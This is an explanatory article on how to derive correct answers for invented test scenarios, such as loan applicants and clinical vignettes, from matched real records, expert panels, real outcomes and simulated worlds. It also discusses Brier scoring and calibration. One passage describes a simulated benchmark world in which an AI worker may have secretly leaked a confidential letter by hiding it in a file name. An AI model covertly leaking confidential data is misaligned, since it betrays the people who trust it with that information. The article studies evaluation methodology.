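# Giving invented test scenarios correct answers by matching them to real records

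## What a correct answer to an invented scenario could be

Researchers often test people and AI models on scenarios, which are short written descriptions of invented cases, each followed by a question. A scenario may concern a patient with chest pain, a family in contact with social services or a government in a crisis. Medical researchers call such a case a vignette. To score the responses, the test designer needs an answer key, the set of answers that count as correct. This key is hard to produce for an invented case because there is no real outcome to look up. One solution is to search records of real cases for those that resemble the scenario, and to use what happened in them as the correct answer. That answer is usually a frequency. If 30 of 100 real patients who resembled the invented one had pneumonia, the correct answer for the scenario is 30 percent.

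### Why designers invent cases

Invented scenarios are attractive largely because the designer controls them. Two doctors who see different patients are hard to compare, because one may have had easier cases. In *Assessing competence of mid-level providers delivering primary health care in India*, interviewers acted out the same imaginary patients for every health worker, which made the scores comparable. Invented scenarios also let a designer change one detail and keep the rest fixed. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's consumer health tool 60 vignettes in 16 versions each. The versions differed only in the patient's race and sex, whether the patient mentioned an obstacle to getting care, and whether the patient passed on a misleading remark, such as a friend's view that it was nothing serious.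 In borderline cases, the remark raised the share of responses with changed advice from 3.3 to 13.3 percent.

That finding needs no answer key because each vignette serves as its own comparison. The same study also found that in 52 percent of responses to emergencies, the tool advised seeing a doctor within a day or two instead of going to the emergency department. This result depends on an answer key, because somebody first had to decide which vignettes were emergencies.

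Invented cases also cover situations that real caseloads rarely contain. *Validation of a New Method for Testing Provider Clinical Quality* reports that tuberculosis patients come to Tanzanian clinics too rarely for it to be practical to watch doctors treat them, so researchers there have used vignettes instead. *Applying Nociplastic Pain Criteria in Chronic Musculoskeletal Conditions* gives the same reason for inventing patients with rare combinations of features. *Synthetic Longitudinal Case Notes for Human Services* (2026) offers invented case notes for developing and testing methods because privacy concerns make real ones difficult to share, though it warns against treating the invented notes as a formal guarantee of privacy.

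Tests of AI models also need new material, because a model may have seen the outcome of a real event in its training data. *Hindcast* (2026), a benchmark that replays prediction markets, starts from the problem that questions about settled events risk this contamination, while questions about open events force the tester to wait. Fictional scenarios avoid both problems. *AGIBenchmark* (2026) consists of 24 families of tasks about fictional people, firms and documents, none of them public before the test.

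Some questions about an invented scenario can be answered from its text. One family of *AGIBenchmark* tasks tests whether a model has understood an invented medication leaflet, and anyone can check the response against the leaflet. But the text doesn't contain the answer to questions about what will happen next or what is really wrong with the patient. *Challenges in evaluating the accuracy of AI-containing digital triage systems*, a systematic review, lists other weaknesses of invented cases: unrepresentative mixes of conditions, symptoms that are too clear and wording that no patient would use. Doctors also do less with real patients than they say they would in hypothetical cases. These other problems affect how far a score carries over to practice, but responses can't be scored at all without an answer key.

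### A loan applicant who does not exist

One example is an invented firm applying for a small-business loan. All the figures below about the firm and the lender's files are also invented.

> A bakery with six employees has been in business for four years in a town of 40,000. Its owner asks a bank for $60,000 over five years to buy a second oven and start supplying cafés. She previously ran a supermarket bakery for ten years. Sales last year were $480,000, up 5 percent. The firm paid one supplier late two years ago but otherwise has a clean credit history. A local café chain has promised a contract but not signed it.

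The question is whether the firm will default within a year of receiving the loan, where default means falling 90 days behind on payments. Real lenders use similar written descriptions. *Unleashing the power of text for credit default prediction* (2025) describes a lending process in which loan officers visit the business and write an assessment of the borrower's experience, trade and willingness to repay. Underwriters then read this assessment alongside the financial information and decide whether to lend.

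Suppose a test designer can search a lender's files on past loans. The most similar record is for another four-year-old bakery that borrowed for an oven and defaulted in the ninth month of the loan. If the designer uses this outcome as the answer key, the correct answer is "default", usually coded as 1.

The designer might instead count. The files hold 400 loans to food businesses with three to five years of trading, fewer than ten employees and at most one late payment. Of these firms, 32 defaulted within the year, which is 8 percent. A group of real cases whose outcome frequency a designer applies to a scenario is a reference class, and the share of its members that had the outcome is the base rate. The recorded features that decide which firms belong, such as years of trading, are attributes. On this reading the correct answer is 0.08. (Other groupings of the same files would give other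 rates, a difficulty with a literature of its own.)

The designer might instead show the paragraph to three experienced underwriters. If all three expect the firm to repay, the answer key becomes "no default", or 0.

The answer key could therefore hold 1, 0.08 or 0, and each would be correct for what it records. The 1 records that the other bakery defaulted, and the 0.08 is the share of the 400 firms that did. The 0 is the verdict of underwriters who read the text and reasonably concluded that the firm would repay, since 92 percent of such firms do.

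### What each candidate is worth

A single outcome is the weakest of these, although it is the normal answer key for questions about real events. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) explains why. The best possible forecast may be 0.167, about one in six, yet the recorded result will be 0 or 1. With a real event, the tester at least has the result of the case in question, and luck averages out over many questions. The invented bakery has no result of its own, only that of the most similar real record. If the second most similar record had ranked first, the key would probably have flipped.

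Expert verdicts are common in medicine. For the ChatGPT Health test, three physicians used published guidelines to assign each vignette a level of urgency. They agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.90 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). For half the vignettes, they accepted either of two neighboring levels. *Can large language models accurately triage oculoplastic referrals?* (Paris, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) scored five models against expert triage on 100 hypothetical referrals for eyelid, tear-duct and eye-socket problems.

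A score against such a key measures agreement with the experts, so the highest achievable score depends on how far the experts agree among themselves. In *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026) used 500 chest X-rays that five radiologists had each labeled for nine findings. They took the majority label as correct and scored three other radiologists against it. Where all five had agreed, the three matched the majority label about 95 percent of the time. Where the five had split three to two, they matched it 63 percent of the time, close to the 60 percent expected if each had the same chance as a panel member of siding with the majority. Nothing suggests that they read these X-rays less skillfully. A key from a single expert has the same problem, but one opinion gives no way to measure disagreement. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to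 Be Right?* (2026) points out that 94 percent accuracy against expert labels does not mean that a system matches clinical reality 94 percent of the time.

The frequency has an advantage over both because it comes from events rather than opinions, and from enough events to reduce the effect of luck. It still depends on human choices. Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026), in *Position*, argue that people construct every "ground truth", the machine-learning term for the values against which developers train and test a model. One of their examples is a widely used dataset of mushrooms labelled "edible" or "poisonous". Its makers labelled species of unknown edibility "poisonous", and users can no longer tell which ones those were. Loan files involve similar decisions. If a bank renegotiates a failing loan on day 89, it records no default, so the 8 percent depends on how often banks do that.

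### Scoring a probability

If the answer key can be a probability, the responses should be probabilities too, and there are two standard ways to judge them. One is calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. For example, when a calibrated forecaster gives each of many firms an 8 percent chance of default, about 8 percent of them default.

The other is the Brier score, which takes its name from a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a score that would give forecasters no reason to announce anything other than what they believed. In the form now usual for yes-or-no questions, it is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, averaged over cases, and lower is better. A model that gives a firm a 20 percent chance of default scores (0.20 − 0)²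 = 0.04 if the firm repays and (0.20 − 1)² = 0.64 if it defaults. Now let a forecaster who cannot tell the 400 firms apart give all of them the same probability:

| Probability stated for every firm | Score for each of the 32 that defaulted | Score for each of the 368 that repaid | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.0800 |
| 0.08 | 0.8464 | 0.0064 | 0.0736 |
| 0.20 | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.0880 |

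The base rate wins, and it always will. If a share *p* of the firms default and the forecaster says *q* for each, the average score works out as *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)². The forecaster has no influence over the first part, and the second part vanishes only when *q* equals *p*. Brier made the same observation with ten real rain forecasts. It rained on three of the ten occasions, so a forecaster with no skill at telling them apart would have done best to say 30 percent every time, for a score of 0.42; saying 20 percent every time would have scored 0.44. The actual forecasts, which did distinguish between occasions, scored 0.19. (Brier added up the errors for "rain" and "no rain", so his figures are twice what the modern form would give.)

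The table also shows that a flat "no default" loses only 0.0064 per firm when defaults are rare. A model that answers 0.08 for the invented bakery gives the best answer the files support, but if the key is the fate of the one most similar bakery, and that bakery defaulted, the model's penalty is 0.8464.

### How a probability can be correct when every case ends one way

One objection to treating an 8 percent chance of default as the correct answer for a firm is that the firm either defaults or repays, and a sufficiently well-informed observer might have known which. Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020) answer this objection with a thought experiment in *Outcome Indistinguishability*. Suppose half of all individuals are certain to have some outcome, the other half are certain not to, and no feasible computation can tell the two groups apart. Then a probability of one half is the best available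 estimate for every individual, and no observer with limited computing power could refute it from the data, even though the outcomes don't depend on chance.

Dawid (2014), in *On Individual Risk*, a survey of what such numbers might mean, reaches a similar conclusion by considering what information the forecaster has. Calibration alone does not single out one correct forecast. Where it rains on half of all days, a forecaster who always says 50 percent is calibrated, but so is a better-informed one who says only 0 or 100 percent and is never wrong. Calibrated forecasters who have the same information, however, must agree. Dawid's simplest example is a questionnaire that sorts offenders into nine categories of risk. If a forecaster knows only the category, she must give everyone in it the same probability, and her forecasts are calibrated only if that probability equals the category's actual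 rate of reoffending. By the same reasoning, 0.08 is the correct answer for a food business if one knows only its years of trading, number of employees and credit history. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, makes the point more generally, arguing that probability is always the probability of one thing given another. He concedes that this leaves open which condition to use.

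Some philosophers and statisticians object to applying the figure to an individual. Dawid considers the risk that a man called Sam will die within the year. One can count the deaths among people of Sam's age, sex and smoking habits, and Dawid thinks the number is useful. He does not call it Sam's own risk, because it ignores Sam's many other characteristics, and he doubts that objective individual risks exist at all. *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024) also warns against reading a calibrated group rate as the probability for one member of the group. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) argues that there is no real problem here, because different methods are calibrated on different sets of cases and one can pick a method that is calibrated on the sets one cares about.

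An invented applicant is in one respect an easier case than Sam. Unlike Sam, who has a medical history whether or not anyone has written it down, the bakery has no facts beyond those in its paragraph, so a count can miss only details that the reader can see. The lender's files may well contain nothing about the owner's ten years in a supermarket bakery or the unsigned contract, and a reader will give weight to both. In that case, 0.08 is the correct answer for a scenario without those two details. The matching error is the difference between the frequency in the matched records and the probability that the full scenario warrants.

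A designer can shrink that gap by including fewer details. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) tests language models on whether a described person has diabetes or prediabetes. A typical description mentions a man of about 50 to 64 with a history of high blood pressure and obesity. Every item is a variable in a large US health survey, so almost nothing in the description is unmatched. The "ground-truth" probability comes from the survey's respondents, with at least 100 for each combination of features. But these descriptions have much less detail than a loan officer's report, and a test built from them measures a model's recall of population statistics more than its ability to weigh a case.

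Högberg and colleagues cite one definition of ground truth that requires direct observation of a real system, which rules out the output of models and simulations. The 8 percent meets this definition for the 400 firms but not for the bakery, which doesn't exist. The bakery's year can't be rerun either. *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026), by contrast, asks models to make forecasts about simulated worlds that can be rerun, and scores the answers against an estimate of the true probability. Whether a frequency from real records can count as ground truth for the bakery depends in large part on whether firms with an unsigned contract and an experienced owner default at about the same rate as the other firms in the count, which a designer can at least try to find out.

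## Choosing where the correct answer comes from

Before matching anything, a designer has to decide whether matched records are the right source for the answer key. The three alternatives are to have experts read the scenario and give a verdict, to replace the invented case with a real one that has a recorded outcome, or to write a small simulated world with fixed rules and probabilities and set the scenario there.

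| Source | What the answer means | What can make it wrong | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert panel | What these experts conclude from the text | Another panel might conclude something else | Experts' time for every scenario |
| Real outcome of a real case | What happened to that person or firm | Luck, errors in the record | Access to case files, and many cases before luck averages out |
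| Simulated world | The exact probability under the author's rules | Nothing inside that world except programming mistakes, but the rules may not resemble reality | Designing and checking each world by hand |
| Matched records | How often the outcome occurred in similar real cases | Poor matches, too few records, records from a different population | Access to a large set of records with the right attributes |

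### Expert panels

Symptom checkers are apps and websites that take a person's symptoms and return possible diagnoses, advice on how urgently to seek care (triage), or both. Researchers have tested them on vignettes for more than a decade, usually treating doctors' verdicts as the correct answers. *How to Evaluate the Accuracy of Symptom Checkers and Diagnostic Decision Support* (Kopka and Feufel, 2026) traces the usual procedure to a 2015 study by Semigran and colleagues. That study used 45 vignettes from textbooks and other medical sources: 15 emergencies, 15 cases for an ordinary doctor's visit and 15 that patients could treat themselves. Two physicians rated each vignette separately and then discussed their disagreements. Later studies have taken the correct answers from one physician, several physicians, recordings of telephone triage or the researchers' own judgment.

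Once a key like this exists, reusing it takes almost no work. In *Triage Accuracy of Symptom Checker Apps*, Schmieding, Kopka and colleagues (2022) tested 22 apps in 2020 on the same 45 vignettes, scored with the same key. The median app gave the correct triage advice for 55.8 percent of vignettes, compared with 59.1 percent in 2015. They could make that comparison only because the key had not changed. But the vignettes had been public for five years, and developers may have trained their apps on them. Schmieding and colleagues also note that the right level of care for a diagnosis can differ between countries' health systems.

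Kopka and Feufel sort the published criticisms into four groups: how far the results generalize, how testers enter the symptoms, how researchers assign the correct answers and which metrics they report. In response, they propose a set of recommendations called the Symptom Checker Accuracy Reporting Framework (SCARF). Critics object to the idealized symptoms and unrepresentative mixes of conditions already mentioned. They also object that clinicians usually write the vignettes in hindsight, knowing the diagnosis and often the laboratory results, which a patient at home does not have.

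A second difficulty is that several answers may be defensible, because most vignettes describe a new complaint that no one has investigated yet. Schmieding and colleagues point out that more than one diagnosis or level of urgency may be reasonable until a scan or blood test settles the question. Kopka and Feufel leave open whether a "correct" answer should be the main outcome, and suggest that it may matter more whether the advice is safe and appropriate for the person.

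*What is the suitability of clinical vignettes in benchmarking* (El-Osta, Webber and colleagues, 2022) measured how much the answers depend on the panel. Britain's Royal College of General Practitioners supplied 139 vignettes with its own diagnoses and triage advice. Three outside GPs then judged the same vignettes without seeing the college's answers. Agreement on triage, measured by kappa, was 0.66 for self-care, 0.44 for urgent care and 0.24 for primary care. The college marked 32 cases as urgent, while the three GPs marked 45, 38 and 83.

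Some of that gap comes from the instructions. The college based its triage advice on the most likely diagnosis, while the researchers asked the GPs to base theirs on the most serious one. If a patient probably has indigestion but might be having a heart attack, the two rules lead to different advice, even though neither doctor has misread the case. El-Osta and colleagues say that in primary care there is often no single correct answer.

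The researchers then merged the two sets of answers into a third key. The measured triage accuracy of one symptom checker, Healthily, rose from 43.3 percent under the college's key to 61.9 percent under the merged one. Much of that gain may reflect how the researchers counted missing answers. The results table lists 127 of 556 runs as having no triage advice under the college's key but only 14 under the merged key, although the app's output was the same.

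Larger panels and more discussion can make a key more stable. Kopka and Feufel recommend that two physician panels rate every case independently and then discuss the cases until they agree. They suggest at least 45 vignettes, a number they chose because one evaluator can manage it, and they concede that this takes more resources than the old procedure. Hammoud, Douglas and colleagues (2024) describe a larger effort in *Evaluating the Diagnostic Performance of Symptom Checkers*. They work for Avey, which makes one of the six symptom checkers they tested. Three in-house physicians compiled 400 vignettes, and seven outside physicians reviewed them over about seven weeks. A reviewer who rejected a vignette could propose changes, and the in-house team revised it and sent it out again until at least five of the seven accepted it.

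This procedure produces agreement partly by rewriting the cases, which probably makes them clearer than real ones and so adds to the idealization that critics of vignettes object to. The answers still weren't obvious to other doctors. When three more experienced physicians diagnosed the finished vignettes, the best and worst differed by 22.8 percent in how often their leading diagnosis matched the key.

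In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) looked for the causes of such disagreement in a much larger dataset, HealthBench, which contains physicians' judgments on whether AI responses to health questions meet particular criteria. The physicians split on 22.5 percent of 29,511 cases. Differences in physicians' strictness explained very little of this, since physician identity accounted for only 2.4 percent of the variation in judgments. Missing context or ambiguous wording in the question made the odds of a split about two and a half times as high, while real medical uncertainty did not raise them. Even so, missing context and ambiguity explained only about 3 percent of the variation in disagreement, and most of that variation remained unexplained.

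Adding detail to a scenario may help a panel agree on the answer, but it also makes the scenario harder to match to records. If the paragraph about the bakery said whether the café chain had ever dropped a supplier, underwriters might agree more readily on whether the bakery would default, but lenders' databases are unlikely to record this.

### The real outcome of a real case

A designer can avoid expert opinion by taking a real case, turning it into text and using what happened as the answer. This is less common in medicine than one might expect. *Evaluating digital triage symptom checker with historical triage-related adverse events* (2025) describes a test of a symptom checker on real cases that had reached regulators because the original triage was wrong. The checker was right on 91 percent of them. Most earlier studies, according to the paper, used invented or simulated vignettes. Cases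 that were once triaged wrongly are a demanding test, but they can't show how the tool would do with ordinary patients.

Luck in single outcomes averages out only over many cases. Suppose two forecasters are judging real firms that each have an 8 percent chance of default. One always says 8 percent and the other always says 20. It takes about 80 loans before the first forecaster's expected lead in Brier score is twice its standard error, a common threshold for treating a difference as real. If the second forecaster says 10 percent instead of 20, it takes about 2,900. If the answer key gave the 8 percent probability instead of whether each firm defaulted, the difference between the forecasters would be visible on the first scenario.

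Real cases also lack much of the appeal of invented ones, because the designer can't freely change their details. If the designer removes a late payment from a real firm's history, for example, the recorded outcome belongs to a firm that no longer matches the text. Real cases work best when the designer has many of them and is willing to leave them unchanged.

### A simulated world

The designer of a simulated world writes the rules that produce the outcomes, so they can calculate the correct probability instead of estimating it. Dai, Tang and colleagues (2026) built three such worlds in *ProbabilityBench*. In the first, a model judges whether a scientific paper will be accepted after peer review; in the second, whether an AI worker has hidden a confidential letter in a file name; and in the third, whether a company will default on its debts within a year.

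In the default world, for example, each company has eight factors that affect default, such as how much cash its operations generate, how large its cash reserve is and how much debt it must soon repay. Each factor has three levels, with probabilities that the authors chose. Each company also has a random adjustment, which no memo reveals and which is zero in 76 percent of cases. The company defaults if its cash generation, cash reserve, access to refinancing and random adjustment add up to less than its debt service and the principal due. Because this rule is fixed, someone who knew all the factors and the adjustment would know for certain whether the company defaults.

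The model reads only a short memo, which leaves some factors out. One example, assembled here from the published settings, is a company in an economy that is neither growing fast nor shrinking. Its cash generation counts for 5 units and its refinancing for 1.5, and it owes 8. The memo gives all of this but omits the cash reserve, which may be worth 1, 3 or 5 units. The random adjustment can be −3, −1, 0, 1 or 3.

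| Hidden cash reserve | Probability of that reserve | Resources before adjustment | Adjustments that cause default | Chance of default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.48 | 7.5 | −3, −1 or 0 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 0.27 | 9.5 | −3 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 11.5 | none | 0 |

The correct answer for the memo is the average chance of default across the possible reserves, weighted by the probability of each reserve: 0.48 × 0.88 + 0.27 × 0.03 + 0.25 × 0 = 0.43. In general, the exact probability is the total probability of all hidden states that fit the memo and lead to default, divided by the total probability of all hidden states that fit the memo. If the memo had disclosed a reserve of 1 unit, the correct answer for the same company would have been 0.88.

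The file-name world has too many states to list, since a 16-letter identifier has about 4 × 10²² possible values, but a short calculation gives the answer. Half the time, the worker leaks the secret letter by copying it into a fixed position in an otherwise random identifier. Suppose the memo narrows the secret letter to eight candidates, and the letter in that position is one of them. That particular letter would appear there with probability 1/8 if the worker were leaking and 1/26 if not. The chance that the worker leaked the letter is therefore (1/8) ÷ (1/8 + 1/26), or about 0.765.

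These probabilities hold for the memo only if its wording neither adds nor loses information. Dai and colleagues therefore use one fixed phrase for each level of each factor, so that a program can recover every visible factor from the text and nothing hidden can affect the wording. This makes the memos rather stiff. More natural prose, such as a language model's, would have to meet the same two conditions.

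Every memo has an exact probability, so Dai and colleagues can score a response without waiting for an outcome. They use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the stated probability equals the exact one and grows as the two move apart. For the company above, an answer of 0.20 would score about 0.14. They tested 16 models: eight ordinary generative models and eight "decision models", which return a probability directly. Each model saw 25 example memos with their outcomes before each test case. GPT-5.6 Terra came closest to the exact probabilities in the peer review world, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 came closest in the other two. Decision models were usually the better value, accounting for ten of the fourteen cases in which no other model was both cheaper and more accurate.

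More examples did not always help. In peer review, GPT-5.6 Luna's average divergence rose from 0.199 with no examples to 0.411 with fifty. Based on the published figures, a forecaster who ignored the memos and always gave the overall acceptance rate, 24.1 percent, would score about 0.36, which is better than Luna did with fifty examples.

Dai and colleagues also used their worlds to test statistical methods, including one that matches similar cases. With real data, statisticians have to estimate a task's irreducible error, the share of cases that even the best possible predictor would get wrong with the information available. One way is to predict each case from the most similar other cases. In the peer-review and default worlds, these nearest-neighbor estimates often stayed above the true value even with 4,000 samples. The problem was worst when the memos disclosed the most. Removing the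 irrelevant details lowered the estimates, but they were still too high.

A likely reason is that close neighbors are rare. The default world has 78,732 combinations of sector, business cycle and factor levels, so most of the 4,000 companies have no exact match in the sample, and the nearest neighbor differs in something that matters. Matching an invented scenario to real records on many attributes at once is likely to cause the same problem. A count of 400 loans that agree on three or four attributes avoids this problem, but ignoring all the other attributes is a different source of error.

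### An exact answer about an invented world

A simulated world has precise answers only because its author made everything up. In ProbabilityBench's default world, 21.1 percent of companies default within a year because the chosen settings produce that figure. The memos also give the number of employees, which by design has no effect on default. A model that has learned from real lending that small firms are riskier will lose points for applying this knowledge. Dai and colleagues describe all their parameters as synthetic settings they chose, and they supply example memos because a model can't learn how the simulated world works from a single memo. A good score therefore shows that a model can work out a probability from evidence under unfamiliar rules, but not that it knows how often real businesses fail.

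The 8 percent from the lender's files, by contrast, comes from real loans, but it is inexact in several ways. A sample of 32 defaults among 400 loans is consistent with an underlying rate of roughly 5 to 11 percent. The files also cover only applicants the lender accepted, while the invented owner is still waiting for a decision. Her supermarket experience and the unsigned contract, which nobody has recorded, add matching error.

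The sources also differ in how much work they take. Dai and colleagues report that their three worlds took substantial manual work to design and verify, and each new subject needs a new world. Rerunning an existing simulation, as in *ForecastBench-Sim*, saves some of this work but gives only an estimate. With records, most of the work comes at the start, in getting access and putting the attributes into usable form. After that, adding another scenario about a small food business takes little more than another search.

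A designer can also use both. Dai and colleagues suggest testing evaluation methods in their simulated worlds before relying on them where the truth is unavailable, and matching can be tested this way. The designer draws a few thousand simulated companies, treats them as a lender's files, matches a new memo to them and compares the resulting frequency with the exact probability. The size of the error won't carry over to real loans, but a procedure that fails in a simple world with perfect records is unlikely to work with a bank's records.

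### When matching is the better choice

Matching suits questions about events that somebody routinely records, such as loan default, readmission to hospital or a child's return to foster care, but not questions about what someone ought to do. Records show what banks did with similar applicants, and if the banks were too cautious, an answer key based on their decisions will also be too cautious. A panel is a more natural source for such questions, even though its members disagree, because the answers are judgments.

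The choice also depends on the purpose of the test. A simulated world is of little use for checking whether a model's expectations fit the real one. It is better if the designer only wants to see whether a model can combine several pieces of evidence into a sensible probability, because any shortfall is then due to the model rather than to errors in the answer key.

The records also need to include the details that should affect the answer, and the search needs to leave enough matching cases. A scenario that depends on the owner's character or a customer's promise can't be matched if the records don't include those details, however many loans the bank has made. Removing the unrecorded detail sometimes helps, but if that detail was the point of the scenario, experts are probably the only source left.

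Finally, the error in the key has to be small compared with the differences the test is meant to detect. Suppose the true probability for the bakery is between 5 and 11 percent. If one model answers 10 percent and another 20, the first is closer for any true value in that range. If the answers are 7 and 10 percent, the key of 8 percent favors the first model, but a true value of 9 percent would favor the second. Chance errors like this tend to cancel out over many scenarios, but an error shared by all the scenarios does not. If the lender's borrowers were safer than the applicants described, every answer in the key is too low, and a model that underestimates risk will score better than it should.

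## Answers taken from published rates and decision rules in clinical vignette studies

Long before anyone put such questions to AI models, medical researchers asked doctors how likely an invented patient was to have a disease and compared their answers with a "correct" figure. In the vignette studies described here, the researchers took this figure from a decision rule that others had fitted to patient records, or from published research on the disease, rather than searching hospital records for similar patients. Someone else had therefore already chosen the reference class, usually for another purpose.

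Most of these figures are pretest probabilities, meaning the probability that a patient has a disease before anyone knows the test result.

### Reading the answer off a decision rule

A decision rule is a scoring scheme for one diagnosis or prognosis. Its developers typically start with records of patients whose outcomes are known, work out which findings were associated with the disease and give each finding a number of points. They or later researchers then report how often patients with a given total had the disease. A test designer adds up the points for the invented patient and uses the reported frequency for that total as the correct answer. The reference class is everyone in the records with the same total, and only the attributes that earn points affect the answer.

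In *Generating pre-test probabilities* (2004), Attia, Sibbritt and colleagues used three such rules. They mailed a questionnaire to randomly chosen general practitioners and physicians in New South Wales and north-west England, and 819 replied.

| Invented patient | Question | Key | Australian answers within 20 points | UK answers within 20 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man of 65, two bouts of chest pain after exertion | Does he have ischemic heart disease? | 67% | 54% | 48% |
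| Woman of 55, painful swollen calf three weeks after major surgery | Does she have a clot in a deep leg vein? | 17% | 6.7% | 12% |
| Man of 65, new irregular heartbeat and treated high blood pressure | Will he have a stroke within ten years? | 35% | 57% | 65% |

The heart and stroke results are less informative than they look. A doctor who answered 50 percent to every question would have been within the limit on both, missing by 17 points on the heart question and 15 on the stroke question. Only about half of the real respondents were within the limit on each question.

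The leg-clot result is more striking. Among the Australians, 90 percent gave answers at least 30 percentage points away from the key of 17 percent. Since an estimate can't be below zero, they must all have answered 47 percent or more. Attia and colleagues attribute this to a detail in the scenario. The woman's right calf measured 27 cm and her left 25 cm, but the rule counts swelling only when the difference is at least 3 cm. The doctors therefore read about a swollen leg that added nothing to her score under the rule.

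The doctors and the score may both have been wrong here. If patients with 2 cm of swelling have clots more often than patients with the same score and no swelling, then 17 percent is too low for this woman. The score can't show by how much, though the developers' records might. One centimeter is unlikely to explain a gap of 30 points or more, so most of the doctors probably did overestimate the risk, though it is harder to say by how much.

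In *Estimating disease likelihood*, an editorial in the same issue, Scott (2004) accepted that doctors are poor at putting numbers on risk but had doubts about the answer keys, mostly for the chest-pain case. He thought few experienced doctors would want to estimate the chance of angina without knowing what the pain felt like or whether the man had other risk factors. He also distrusted the rule because it treated quick relief from nitroglycerine as a sign of angina, which newer evidence contradicted. He considered the other two scenarios more complete and their rules more robust.

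The scenario deliberately left out details because the question called for an estimate before the doctor took the rest of the history. Counting all patients who fit the sparse description would still give a correct answer. But a decision rule requires a value for each of its items, and the scenario does not mention one of them, nitroglycerine. Whoever calculates the answer key has to leave that item out, assume a value or average over the possible values, and each choice can give a different number.

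*Unknown is not normal* (2026) tests whether respondents treat an unrecorded finding as a normal one without saying so. Its 1,200 invented cases cover six clinical calculators, including one for chest pain with 11 inputs. Half of the cases are designed so that the documented facts do not determine the patient's risk category, which makes this error possible to score. The cases are not realistic, however, because the designers drew nearly all the inputs independently, whereas real symptoms tend to occur together.

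Scott also objected that the single percentage attached to a score is an average over a range of observed frequencies, all of which would probably lead a doctor to do the same thing. Scoring answers by whether they fall within 20 points of the figure allows for this to some extent, but the margin doesn't depend on how uncertain each figure is.

### Writing the scenario to fit the rule

De Alencastro, Locatelli and colleagues (2020), in *Correlation of clinical decision-making with probability of disease*, avoided some of these difficulties by choosing a score first and then writing a patient who had it. Half of their 24 vignettes were about sore throats and half about possible appendicitis. Each half covered six risk levels, with a male and a female version of each description. The correct answer for each vignette was a probability range taken from studies of patients with that score. General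 practitioners, mostly in Switzerland and the United States, gave a correct probability 39 percent of the time for sore throat and 29 percent for appendicitis.

The scoring partly explains the low appendicitis figure. The ranges were 0–39, 47–58, 50–64, 57–71, 61–79 and 66–99 percent, so most of them overlap. The researchers assigned each answer to the range with the nearest midpoint. Suppose the correct range is 61–79 percent and a doctor says 77. The answer lies inside that range, but it counts as an overestimate because it is closer to the midpoint of 66–99.

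For patients with a score of 4, the key was 47–58 percent, but all 87 answers were closer to the lowest range, which means below about 36 percent. Taken at face value, every doctor was wrong. Yet the same study classed a score of 4 as low risk and recommended treating the symptoms without further tests, which would be odd advice for a patient with an even chance of appendicitis. Across all the appendicitis cases, the doctors' decisions agreed fairly well with the recommendations (a weighted kappa of 0.74), even though their probabilities mostly did not match the key.

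De Alencastro and colleagues favor the explanation that doctors decide well without accurate probability estimates. Another possible explanation is that the published frequencies were too high for patients in general practice. If the studies behind them enrolled people whom a hospital already suspected of having appendicitis, patients with the same symptoms in a family doctor's office would be less likely to have it. This would be a population shift, a difference in place, period or selection between the records and the cases the scenario represents. The survey can't separate these explanations because it has no outcomes for patients like the ones it describes.

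### Taking a range from published research

Many common complaints have no decision rule, so researchers use published studies of how often patients have the disease. The best-known example is *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing*, by Morgan, Pineles and colleagues (2021). They asked 553 US primary care practitioners, just over half of them doctors in training, about four patients and one abstract problem. For each patient, the practitioners estimated the probability of disease before a test, after a positive result and after a negative one.

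After finalizing the questions, the researchers looked for evidence. They preferred recent systematic reviews, and where none existed, they agreed on weighted averages from studies that guidelines often cited. The physicians overseeing the project then settled the answers by consensus, based on their judgment of this literature rather than guesses at a diagnosis.

When a scenario is finished before its answer is sought in published studies, the studies have to fit the patient as written, because the author can no longer change the patient to resemble the people studied. The pneumonia case shows the difficulty. A previously healthy 35-year-old woman who smokes has had five days of fatigue, a productive cough and worsening breathlessness. Her temperature has reached 38.9°C, her heart rate is 105, and her breath sounds are reduced in the lower right lung. The answer key puts her chance of pneumonia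 at 25 to 42 percent, while the median answer was 80 percent.

Respondents also missed the key after both X-ray results, but these were not separate mistakes. Morgan and colleagues describe the strength of a test by its likelihood ratio, the number by which a result multiplies the odds of disease (the probability divided by one minus the probability). For pneumonia, they give a likelihood ratio of 2.57 for a positive X-ray and 0.33 for a negative one. A starting probability of 25 percent gives odds of 0.25 ÷ 0.75 = 0.33. Multiplying these odds by 2.57 gives 0.86, which is a probability of 46 percent, the lower end of the key after a positive X-ray. The same calculation gives the other ends.

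| Stage | Key | Median answer | Starting from 80% and applying the published ratios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the X-ray | 25–42% | 80% | 80% |
| After a positive X-ray | 46–65% | 95% | 91% |
| After a negative X-ray | 10–19% | 50% | 57% |

Given their first estimates, the respondents adjusted to the X-ray about as much as the evidence warrants. Nearly all of their disagreement with the key is about the first number, and an error in the key's first number would carry through to its other two.

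It is hard to tell from the range alone whether the woman resembles the patients behind it, and the article leaves the supporting studies to an appendix. If a study had enrolled everyone who came to a clinic with a new cough, few of them would have had a high fever, a fast pulse and reduced breath sounds on one side, so the study's rate would be too low for her. If it had enrolled only patients sent for an X-ray because a doctor suspected pneumonia, she would be more typical, though that group would probably include many older people at higher risk. The definition of pneumonia could also differ. A likelihood ratio of 2.57 implies that the X-ray can be wrong, but a study that counted pneumonias by X-ray would have taken the X-ray result as the diagnosis.

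The range reflects only the spread of the figures that the panel accepted, so its width does not account for these possibilities. If all of those figures came from patients with milder illness, they would all be too low.

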